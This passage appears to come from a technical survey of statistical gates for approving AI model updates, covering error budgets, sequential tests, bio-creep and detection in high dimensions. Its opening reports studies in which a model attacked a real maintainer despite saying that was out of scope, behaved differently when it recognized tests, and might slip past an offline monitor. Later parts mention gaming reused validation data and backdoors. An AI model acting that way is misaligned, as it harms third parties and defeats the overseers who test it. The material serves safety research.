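In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model's answers about the attack matched what it did. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during its long task, using the version from just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

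After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

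A gate that relied on such questions would miss the problem in models like this one. Asking a thousand of these questions would measure the model's stated judgment more precisely but would reveal little about its conduct. Watching the model carry out the task did reveal the problem, so the limitation was specific to one type of test.

Tests of conduct can miss an unsafe model that recognizes it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, and none for the still newer Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models suspected this much more often. The researchers therefore could not determine how much of the improvement came from better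 alignment. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, adding more scenarios that it recognizes would not distinguish it from a safe model.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, also never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A gate that counted only attacks would treat the two models alike, although GPT-5.5 might behave worse in an easier setting. Reading the models' reasoning distinguishes these cases, but it isn't fully reliable. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

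The same concern applies to assessments that combine many kinds of evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they doubted that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk. If an assessment would probably result in a finding of "low risk" whether the risk was low or high, that finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change a developer's mind very little.

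METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report. By the data-processing inequality, a second reader of the same evidence can correct the first reader's mistakes but cannot recover information that the evidence lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists one possible gap in the evidence among its limitations, which is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

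### Sending unclear cases to a costlier check

Besides accepting or rejecting an update, a gate can also send it to a slower and better check, such as a long simulation or a detailed investigation by experts. The gate then needs two cutoffs, and it defers every update whose score falls between them.

Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe updates are normally distributed with equal spread. The developer sets the upper cutoff so that the gate immediately accepts 0.1% of unsafe updates, and the lower cutoff so that it immediately rejects 1% of safe ones.

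| Separation Δ | Safe updates accepted immediately | Safe updates deferred | Unsafe updates rejected immediately | Unsafe updates deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 85% | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | 46% | 53% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 82% | 17% | 95% | 4.6% |

At Δ = 2, the initial test settles very few cases, so the developer has to run the more resource-intensive check on most proposals. At Δ = 4, about five in six safe updates don't need that check. Deferral is therefore most useful when the initial test already separates safe from unsafe updates well.

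The overall false accept rate is the share of unsafe updates that the gate accepts immediately, plus the share that it defers and the second check then accepts. At Δ = 2, if the second check wrongly accepts 0.1% of the unsafe updates it receives, the total is about 0.16%. Even if the second check made no errors, the gate would still immediately accept 0.1% of unsafe updates. Over an endless sequence of updates, that constant rate makes the risk sum grow without limit.

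The gate can avoid this by raising its upper cutoff over time. The oracle in Scrivens's framework is a perfect but resource-intensive check. If the developer has the resources to run it, the immediate false accept rate can shrink as 1/n² while the gate and the oracle together still accept 99% of safe updates. Both conditions then hold, but almost every safe update eventually needs the oracle. The gate's own test avoids oracle runs only for the updates it rejects immediately. If 5% of proposals are unsafe, it immediately rejects about 3% of all proposals at Δ = 2 and 6% at Δ = 4.

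Without a perfect check, the blind-spot limit applies to the two stages together. If 1% of unsafe updates look the same as safe ones on both the less intensive test and the more intensive one, the overall true accept rate is at most 100 times the overall false accept rate. The more intensive test therefore needs to measure something that the less intensive one misses.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search with the same two-stage structure, though it screened records of model behavior instead of updates. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which the company's model Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents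 that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access and so missed one of the four. The wider scan reduced the risk of such a miss, but Claude reviewed only the flagged transcripts, so it could not have found an incident in the other 98%.

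## Error budgets for a sequence of accepted updates

More testing makes each decision more reliable, but errors still add up when a gate keeps accepting updates. Statisticians have studied this problem in medicine, where a manufacturer may want to change an approved product many times. They usually divide a fixed error budget among the decisions. In most of this work, a "false acceptance" means accepting an update that doesn't improve average performance, whether or not the update is dangerous.

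### Bio-creep in medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers of machine-learning software deploy updates under a procedure the agency had approved in advance, without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined how such a procedure might go wrong. They measured a diagnostic classifier by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In their framework, an update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves.

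The margin allows useful trade-offs, but small tolerated losses can accumulate. With a margin of 5 points, one update might lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25, and the next might lower specificity by 2.5 points and raise sensitivity by 1.25. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen without statistical error, since a gate given the exact performance of every version would also approve both updates.

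Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern over 200 time points. A policy that tested each proposal only against the latest approved version accepted about nine updates on average, and both sensitivity and specificity fell from about 79% to 72%. Policies that compared each proposal with every previously approved version accepted about one update and ended with both measures at about 78%.

These stricter policies control one of two error measures. The *bad approval count* is the expected number of approvals, within a window of time, that are unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The *bad approval ratio* divides that number by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that also passes a test against the previous benchmark with no loss tolerated. Counting benchmarks rather than all approvals makes the ratio harder to manipulate, because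 a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

In the simulations, the window covered about 15 time points and the limit on the count was 0.2. The budget is restored as old tests leave the window, so the expected number of bad approvals over 200 time points could exceed two. With an infinite window, the budget is never restored, and the policy gradually becomes unable to approve anything, a problem known as alpha-death. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggest a comprehensive review by human experts every couple of years, with an automated policy in between. However, Wu and colleagues point out that restarting an error budget without a separate justification gives up the original lifetime guarantee.

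Error control also relies on stable conditions. In one simulation, the ranking of versions changed over time, so bad updates sometimes looked better than the current version. The policy that controls the bad approval count ended with 63% specificity, compared with 77% for never updating. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that such methods control the error rate only if the data are independent and follow the same distribution throughout.

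### Any false acceptance, or a share of them

Let V be the number of false acceptances in a run and R the total number of acceptances. Statisticians usually control one of two quantities:

- The *familywise error rate* is the probability that V is at least 1. If it is at most 5%, at least 95% of runs contain no false acceptance.
- The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio set to zero when the gate accepts nothing. A rate of 5% allows about 50 false acceptances among 1,000.

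The false discovery rate cannot exceed the familywise error rate, because V/R, the share of acceptances that are false, is at most 1 and is zero in any run without a false acceptance. The two rates are equal if none of the proposals is an improvement, because every acceptance is then false and V/R is 1 in any run with an acceptance.

The difference matters most in long runs. A gate that controls only the share of false acceptances can increase its error allowance by accepting good updates, which helps it avoid alpha-death. But if it keeps accepting updates forever, the number of false acceptances can grow without limit. This may be reasonable when a false acceptance is only a useless prompt change, but if it is an unsafe update, the gate could fail the requirement of bounded total risk.

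### E-values and optional stopping

Like Wald's sequential test, e-values let a gate stop as soon as the evidence is convincing without losing its error guarantee. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses e-values to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its own prompt:

1. The current version and the candidate attempt the same tasks. The gate ignores any task that both solve or both fail.
2. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each remaining result, it bets half its current wealth that the candidate wins. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
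3. The gate accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the current version.

If the candidate is no better, it wins each comparison with probability at most one half, so the average wealth after the next bet is at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 times the current wealth. No stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability p, the expected wealth is at least 20p, so p is at most 5%. This bound is called Ville's inequality. An e-value is any nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the candidate is no better, and a gate that accepts when the e-value reaches 1/α has an error probability of at most α.

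Eight wins in a row are enough to raise the wealth to 20. If the gate bets half its wealth each time, the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the comparisons that count. With smaller bets, the gate can detect weaker improvements but needs more tasks. It can also split its initial wealth among bets of several sizes, and the total is still a valid e-value.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models, using 40 math problems to evaluate each change, and compared it with a greedy gate that accepted any change that raised the score on those problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction whose removal brought a large gain. The greedy gate accepted at least three changes per run on average, of which 30–42% brought no improvement on a separate set of problems. In all five runs, PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful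 instruction. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72–100% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted at most one change in three runs.

PACE limits the error for each candidate but not for the whole run. If an agent tries 100 useless changes, the guarantee allows up to five false acceptances on average.

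### Reserving part of the budget before each test

Wu and colleagues combine such tests with a budget for the whole run in their Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM). In this subsection δ is the total error allowance, not a false accept rate. The gate works as follows:

1. The proposer generates candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
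3. At the kth attempt, it reserves an error level of αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)] before seeing any confirmation results.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh data and installs the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
5. It records the outcome and the error level it used. A failed or interrupted attempt gets no refund.

The levels sum to exactly δ over an infinite sequence, because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and every term after the initial 1 cancels.

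To prove the guarantee, let Hₖ be the event that the kth candidate brings no improvement, and let Aₖ be the event that the gate accepts it.

1. Once the gate has frozen the candidate, the test accepts it with probability at most αₖ if Hₖ holds, whatever happened earlier. Averaging over all possible histories gives P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ αₖ.
2. As with the risk budget B earlier, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which here is at most Σαₖ = δ.

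The attempts need not be independent, and the proposer can learn from every previous result. With δ = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted update raises the true average score. The guarantee requires the test to be valid for each new candidate, so the gate needs fresh data.

### How much evidence the budget requires

The falling error levels make improvements harder to confirm. If a fixed limit on testing also bounds the likelihood ratio, the gate eventually stops accepting updates, as Wu and colleagues showed in Proposition 1. The gate has to run more tests on later candidates to keep detecting gains of the same size.

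For score differences between −1 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient to accept a candidate with true gain μ with probability at least 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

The table uses δ = 5%, a gain of 0.02 (2 percentage points in accuracy) and an 80% chance of acceptance.

| Attempt | Error level αₖ | Paired tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | 82,000 |
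| 1,000 | 1 in 20 million | 144,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 trillion | 231,000 |

The number of tests again grows logarithmically with the number of attempts, so the millionth attempt needs less than five times as many tests as the first. The size of the gain has a much larger effect, since halving it quadruples the number of tests.

These figures are conservative because the formula covers the noisiest possible score differences. Suppose the two versions disagree on only 10% of tasks, with the candidate winning on 6% and losing on 4%. A test that uses this lower variance needs roughly 4,300 pairs at the tenth attempt instead of 82,000.

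Wu and colleagues applied their protocol to an image classifier, with 25,000 paired tests per attempt. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, gained 11.9 points and passed. It raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second, trained from the newly installed version, had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the confirmation test, so the gate rejected it. The run shows the procedure can be carried out in practice, but two attempts provide very little evidence about its long-run error rate.

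### When strict control loses useful updates

In the numerical-integration experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues compared SGM with the quick screen alone and with a gate that confirms each candidate at a constant 5% level. They also simulated abstract proposals that were helpful, useless or harmful, again with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds per setting. The table includes one of these four settings, in which the largest possible gain was 0.10.

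| Experiment | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical integration | Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Numerical integration | Constant 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Numerical integration | SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Abstract proposals | Constant 5% level | 3.95% | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| Abstract proposals | SGM | 0.15% | 0.031 | 6,737 |

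In the numerical experiment, SGM made no false acceptances in 2,000 runs but used about nine times as many evaluations as the screen. Confirming at a constant level did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the confirmation tests account for most of the improvement over the screen. At a stricter numerical tolerance, the screen also made no errors, so SGM's extra tests brought no benefit.

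With abstract proposals, SGM ended with a lower average score than the constant level in all four settings. In the setting shown, it lost about three quarters of the improvement. SGM rejected useful updates mainly to avoid accepting updates with no effect. At least 98.7% of its reduction in error came from runs whose only false acceptances were updates with no effect, and at the constant level, no more than one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful update in any setting.

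Part of this loss was due to the particular test used. With at most 512 observations, the test has a 28.7% chance of accepting an update with a gain of 0.10 at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level for the tenth attempt. Using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, Wu and colleagues calculated that the best possible test would have a 14.6% chance at that level, about three times as high, but would still miss most of these updates.

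### Controlling the share of bad updates

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that allows some bad updates in exchange for more progress. TRUST limits the "false evolution rate", the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. The main experiments used a tolerance of 10 points and a limit of 30%.

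TRUST starts with an error budget of 0.30. After it has accepted R updates, testing the next candidate at level α uses α/(R + 1) of the budget. By default, TRUST uses 0.01 in each of 30 rounds. The first candidate is therefore tested at the 1% level and needs an e-value of 100. After four acceptances, the level is 5% and an e-value of 20 is enough. A language model adjusts how much each test uses according to how promising the candidate looks.

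The guarantee follows from how much TRUST deducts from its error budget for each test. A bad update accepted after R others adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of accepted updates that are bad, because the run then has at least R + 1 acceptances. Its chance of acceptance is at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1), which is the amount deducted. The deductions never total more than 0.30. The argument holds even if the language model's assessments of the candidates are wrong, provided that TRUST sets the test level before the new results are available.

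Gao and colleagues tested agents that modify their own reasoning rules, memory, retrieval and workflow. They used three benchmarks (HotpotQA and DROP for answering questions from text, and APPS for programming) and two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They ran each of the six benchmark-model pairs five times, for 30 rounds per run. The table shows averages over the six pairs. An accepted update counts as false if it did not improve the test score.

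| Gate | Gain in points | Share of false acceptances | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM with a Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM with a Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |

TRUST reduced the share of false acceptances to 2.78%, from 45.59% with the greedy gate, and had a slightly higher average gain. It accepted only about 11–21% of improving candidates, depending on the benchmark and model. These few acceptances could still bring large gains, probably because Gao and colleagues had planted weaknesses in the starting agent, and fixing a few of them may account for most of the improvement. An agent without such obvious flaws might gain much less.

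The averages make the comparison with PACE look clearer than it is, because the reported standard errors imply that TRUST made false acceptances in only two of its 30 runs and PACE in one. TRUST did gain more than PACE in all six combinations, though sometimes by less than a point.

The two SGM baselines accepted only three updates in total across all their runs, despite a generous total error allowance of 50%. This was probably mainly because each candidate was tested on at most 40 examples. Under the Hoeffding bound that Wu and colleagues give, a candidate tested on 40 examples would have to beat the current version by more than 32 points to pass in the first round and by more than 52 points in the last. The baselines also used confidence bounds instead of the betting tests that SGM now uses, so the result doesn't show that controlling the chance of any false acceptance must be this restrictive.

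TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. It allows 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. It also compares each candidate only with the current version, so an agent could lose 9 points at every step without any update counting as bad. This is the same mechanism as bio-creep. In the experiments, though, the average drop from an earlier peak was at most 0.27 points in any combination.

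### Reusing the same validation data

Developers may struggle to get fresh test data for every candidate, so they often reuse the same examples. Reuse can invalidate a test even if the error budget is correct. In an extreme case, a proposer might learn the answers to all 40 of the gate's problems and write them into the prompt. The candidate would then win every comparison that counts without being any better on new problems.

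ZayxShawn reuses the same problems in every round and treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question that the theorem doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues keep their test valid by drawing a new random sample from a fixed pool after freezing each candidate. Their guarantee applies to the average score on that pool, so an agent that memorized the pool would satisfy it without improving on anything else.

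Gao and colleagues use a pool of 200 examples and draw up to 40 in each round. By the tenth round, the gate has already used about 87% of the pool on average. TRUST therefore requires a better result on examples it may have used before. In the main setting, it raises the required score difference by 2 points for an example that has certainly been used before, and by 1 point for an example with a 50% chance of having been used.

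The guarantee assumes that this correction is at least as large as the advantage an unacceptable candidate gains from reused examples. Gao and colleagues don't give a way to measure that advantage. On HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model, the share of false acceptances was 23% without the correction, 10% with the main setting and zero with a correction three times as large. These results suggest that the correction helps, but five runs per setting are too few to show how large it needs to be.

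### Gains that hide losses on other tasks

An update can raise the average score while breaking tasks that used to work. Cai and colleagues address this with two requirements. The candidate must improve sufficiently on tasks where the current agent fails, and its performance on tasks where the agent succeeds must not change by more than a set amount on average. The gate accepts the candidate only if the gain on the failed tasks outweighs the largest loss permitted on the others, after allowing for measurement error.

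This caution creates a performance ceiling. Suppose the model either passes or fails each task, and the rule permits an average change of 10 percentage points on tasks that already work. Once the failure rate falls to about 9%, fixing every remaining failure would not outweigh the permitted loss, so the rule rejects every update. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that subtracts the candidate's estimated losses instead of the full permitted amount, which allows it to approve improvements above the first rule's ceiling.

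Their experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, illustrates how many good updates a gate can miss when it has little data. They generated 288 modifications and evaluated them on separate tasks. About a third appeared to improve enough without changing too much elsewhere, but the gate, which had 48 validation tasks for each group of candidates, approved only two. In one rejected case, the estimated contribution from fixing failures was 14.6 points, above the required 5, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8. Further testing supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks.

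### Average scores and rare severe harm

All these guarantees concern average performance or the measures chosen for approval. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses, and Cai and colleagues limit their guarantees to expected rewards and average changes. Separate requirements for each group of patients or tasks can reveal some losses that an overall average hides, but they are much less useful for a harm that is rare in every group.

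Suppose an update raises the success rate by 2 percentage points but makes the model leak a password once in every 10,000 tasks. In 82,000 paired tests, it would produce about 1,640 additional successes and eight leaks. If a leak counts as an ordinary failure, the leaks would barely affect the score, and SGM would probably accept the update. That decision would be correct by SGM's standard because the average score did improve.

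A developer could also use the same error budget to test whether the rate of severe harm is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and the gate accepts an update only if no severe harm occurs in any test. With SGM's error levels and a total error allowance of 5%, the tenth attempt needs about 77,000 harm-free tests and the thousandth about 168,000. This gate has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting an update whose rate of severe harm reaches the limit, provided the tests are independent, represent real use and reveal the harm when it occurs.

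## How the number of dimensions changes the limits

A gate may take thousands or millions of an update's parameters as input. Whether this helps depends on how safe and unsafe updates differ and on what the developer already knows about the difference. Small differences spread over many parameters can add up to almost perfect separation. A single difference in an unknown direction gets harder to learn as the number of parameters grows, and a gate trained without unsafe examples may not detect it at all.

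### Small differences that add up

Suppose each of d parameters is normally distributed, with the same spread for safe and unsafe updates and means Δ₁ standard deviations apart. If the parameters are independent within each group, they combine exactly as independent tests do, and the total separation is Δ₁√d.

A difference of 0.01 in one parameter leaves an overlap of 99.6%. The same difference in each of 147,456 parameters, the size of the GPT-2 adapter that Scrivens tested, gives a separation of 3.8 and an overlap of 5.5%. For the 1,261,568-parameter adapter that Scrivens trained for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the separation would be 11.2 and the overlap about two in a hundred million.

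The distributions are still normal, so the theorem on power-law schedules still applies, but it matters much less in practice. With a separation of 6 and a risk budget of 1, the ceiling for a million decisions is about 890,000 safe updates, compared with 87 at a separation of 1.

An overlap assumption that seems mild for one feature can be very strong for thousands. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in studies that compare treated and untreated people without random assignment. Such studies often assume strict overlap, which means that the probability of treatment, given a person's recorded characteristics, always stays between some fixed η and 1 − η. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that the comparison accounts for all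 the relevant differences between the groups, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, and so makes strict overlap less plausible.

D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits the distance between the two groups' means. If the characteristics are uncorrelated, the limit doesn't depend on how many there are. With groups of equal size and η = 10%, the limit is 2.67 standard deviations. The average difference per characteristic is then at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 characteristics and 0.027 with 10,000.

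A gate needs only half of this assumption, a likelihood ratio p+(x)/p−(x) that never exceeds M. The same method of proof gives a simple limit:

1. Take any weighted sum of the features. Its average among safe updates minus its average among unsafe ones equals the average, over unsafe updates, of (sum − its unsafe mean) · (ratio − 1).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of the sum among unsafe updates, multiplied by the square root of the average of (ratio − 1)².
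3. The ratio averages 1 over unsafe updates, so the average of (ratio − 1)² is the average of ratio² minus 1. Averaging ratio² over unsafe updates is the same as averaging the ratio over safe ones, which gives at most M.

The two averages therefore differ by at most √(M − 1) standard deviations. With M = 5.2, as in the earlier example, the limit is 2.05, and 10,000 uncorrelated features can differ by an average of at most 0.02 standard deviations each. A developer who finds larger differences can rule out that value of M and the M·B limit on accepted updates that it implies.

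The argument is weaker when features are correlated. If most features reflect one hidden factor, their means can all differ considerably between the groups even though each additional feature adds little information. Strict overlap is also more plausible when group membership depends on only a few of the recorded features, because the others then add no further information about membership.

When the features separate the groups well, few updates are ambiguous. At a separation of 6, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe updates, the most accurate gate misclassifies 0.135% of them. A bound from D'Amour and colleagues then implies that at most 1.35% of updates have between a 10% and 90% probability of being unsafe. A gate that sends unclear cases to a more resource-intensive check would rarely use that check.

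### Learning one direction from examples

The √d result assumes that the developer already knows which way each parameter differs between safe and unsafe updates. Usually the developer has to learn this from labeled updates, which adds error for every parameter, including those that don't help tell the two apart.

Suppose the total separation between safe and unsafe updates is Δ, regardless of the number of parameters, and lies along one unknown direction. The parameters are independent with standard deviation 1, and the developer has n safe and n unsafe examples. A natural classifier subtracts the average unsafe example from the average safe one to get a direction, w, and scores each update by how far it lies along w.

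1. Each average has an error with variance 1/n per parameter, so w is the true difference plus an error with variance 2/n per parameter.
2. The gap between the mean scores of safe and unsafe updates is the product of w with the true difference. It averages Δ², because the errors average zero.
3. The standard deviation of the scores within each group equals the length of w. The squared length averages Δ² + 2d/n, where the second term is the accumulated error.

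Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the effective separation, provided the developer sets the threshold correctly:

Δ_eff ≈ Δ²/√(Δ² + 2d/n)

The table shows the result for a true separation of 2.

| Parameters d | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1.35 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| 147,456 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 1.52 |
| 1,261,568 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

With 147,456 parameters and 1,000 examples each of safe and unsafe updates, the learned gate accepts only 1.8% of safe updates at a false accept rate of 1%. A gate given the true direction separating the two groups would accept 37%. Keeping even half of the true separation takes about d/6 examples of each kind, where d is the number of parameters. That is roughly 25,000 for the GPT-2 adapter and 210,000 for the Qwen adapter.

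Extra parameters cannot lower the best possible trade-off curve, but they make the learned classifier worse here because the developer doesn't know which ones to ignore. A more sophisticated learning method wouldn't fix this by itself. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) shows that class averaging is optimal for normal classes of equal frequency when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. To do better, the developer needs prior knowledge about the direction that separates safe from unsafe updates, for example that it involves few parameters.

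The loss is smaller if the information grows with the number of parameters. With a difference of 0.01 in every parameter and 1,000 examples of each kind, the effective separation is 0.84 for the GPT-2 adapter and 2.5 for the Qwen one. Learning from these examples removes more than three quarters of the separation in both cases, but the remainder still grows as √d.

The raw parameter count can also overstate the problem. When parameters have unequal variances, the sum of their squared variances replaces d in the error term. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives an error bound with the same dependence. Suppose 1,000 parameters have variance 1 and another million have variance 0.01, so the sum is 1,100. If the difference between safe and unsafe updates lies among the first thousand, the effective separation with 1,000 examples of each kind is 1.6, compared with 0.09 for a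 million parameters of equal variance.

### Noticing an unusual update without unsafe examples

A developer may have many safe updates but no examples of the relevant kind of unsafe update. The gate can then only check whether an update looks unusual, and the simplest measure of this is the update's size.

Suppose safe updates have d independent standard normal parameters, and an unsafe update has the same noise plus a shift of length h in an unknown direction. The squared length of a safe update averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The shift raises the average by h² and, if it is small compared with √d, barely changes the spread. The separation is therefore about

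h²/√(2d)

With h = 5 and a million parameters, this is 0.018. If the gate knew the direction, it would be 5.

The loss occurs because a shift in a fixed direction is almost perpendicular to a safe update. A safe update with a million parameters has a length of about 1,000. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular shift of 5 lengthens it by only about 0.0125, far less than the standard deviation of safe updates' lengths, which is about 0.7.

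The separation reaches 1 at the detection boundary, where h² = √(2d), so h is about 1.2·d^(1/4). The gate reliably detects shifts in unknown directions when they are well above this boundary, but can't distinguish them from noise when they are below it. With a million parameters, the boundary is about 38 standard deviations. Multiplying the number of parameters by 10,000 raises it tenfold.

A gate that measured something other than an update's size would do little better. Suppose the unsafe shift moves every parameter by h/√d, up or down at random, and the gate doesn't know the pattern. If the unsafe likelihood is averaged over all patterns and divided by the safe likelihood, the square of this ratio has a mean of at most e^(h⁴/(2d)) among safe updates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, TPR − δ is then at most half the square root of e^(h⁴/(2d)) − 1. With h = 5 and a million parameters, no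 gate's acceptance rate for safe updates can exceed its rate for unsafe ones by more than 0.9 percentage points. A gate based on size achieves a difference of 0.7 points.

The minimax separation radius is the smallest shift that some test can detect reliably, whatever the shift's direction. Carpentier and Verzelen (2017) explain in *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* that, for shifts involving many coordinates, the square of this radius is of order √d and a test based on squared length is near-optimal. Chhor, Mukherjee and Sen (2022), in *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models*, extend such results to coordinates with unequal noise, where the radius depends on all the variances.

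Shifts confined to a few parameters are much easier to find. For a shift in s parameters, with s at most √d, the squared radius is of order s·ln(1 + d/s²). If an unsafe update moves one parameter out of a million by 8 standard deviations, measuring the update's overall size gives a separation of only 0.045. But a gate that rejects any update with a parameter more than 6 standard deviations from its mean accepts 99.8% of safe updates and only about 2.3% of unsafe ones.

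All these calculations assume that the developer knows how much safe updates vary. But an update's size also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. If every parameter's standard deviation rises by 1%, the squared length of an update with a million parameters grows by about 20,000 on average, while the unsafe shift of 5 adds only 25. Carpentier and Verzelen show that an unknown noise level makes shifts spread over many coordinates harder to detect, but does not change the order of the radius for shifts in at most √d coordinates.

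### Which case do real updates resemble?

In Scrivens's robot experiment, the proposer adds independent normal noise of equal size to every parameter of a safe controller, and about 19% of the proposals are safe. Under this proposer, small differences between safe and unsafe proposals cannot add up across dimensions without limit. Along any one direction, the averages of the two groups differ most if the safe proposals are exactly the top 19%, and the difference is then 1.76 standard deviations. This limit is the same in 240 dimensions as in a million. It applies only to averages, so a gate that uses more complicated patterns may still separate the two groups.

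Scrivens reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091 for systems with 496 to 1,824 parameters. With 496 parameters and the 500 labeled updates used to train the gates, sampling error alone would put the average parameter vectors of safe and unsafe updates about two standard deviations apart. The reported figures therefore probably describe a few summary features or use a different scale, and they are little evidence of how much information the full parameters contain.

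Training produces much more structured changes than random noise does. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) studied updates to Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. In three of them, the 16 strongest of 640 output directions held 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to one type of matrix in the median layer. The change was concentrated, but most of it lay outside those directions.

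A low-rank adapter restricts the update further. Scrivens's Qwen adapter has about 6,000 times fewer parameters than the full model, so a shift of the same strength makes the separation nearly 80 times larger on a measure of size. With h = 5, the separation is still only 0.016. Some variation in the adapter's parameters is also irrelevant, because doubling one of its thin matrices and halving the other changes every parameter but leaves the matrices' product, and therefore the model, unchanged.

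A developer can reduce the dimension much more by choosing features, at the risk of discarding the signal. Suppose the GPT-2 adapter's parameters have a true separation of 2, and the developer has 1,000 examples of each kind. Using all 147,456 parameters gives an effective separation of 0.23. A set of 100 uncorrelated features gives 0.52 if it retains a tenth of the squared separation, and 1.35 if it retains half. But 100 directions chosen at random would typically retain less than a thousandth, for an effective separation of 0.006, so the developer has to choose features using some knowledge of how unsafe updates differ from safe ones.

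### Detecting backdoors from weights and outputs

Recent work on backdoors tests how well such features perform. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a secret trigger. Backdoored updates are only one kind of unsafe update, but researchers can plant the backdoors themselves, so they know each update's true label.

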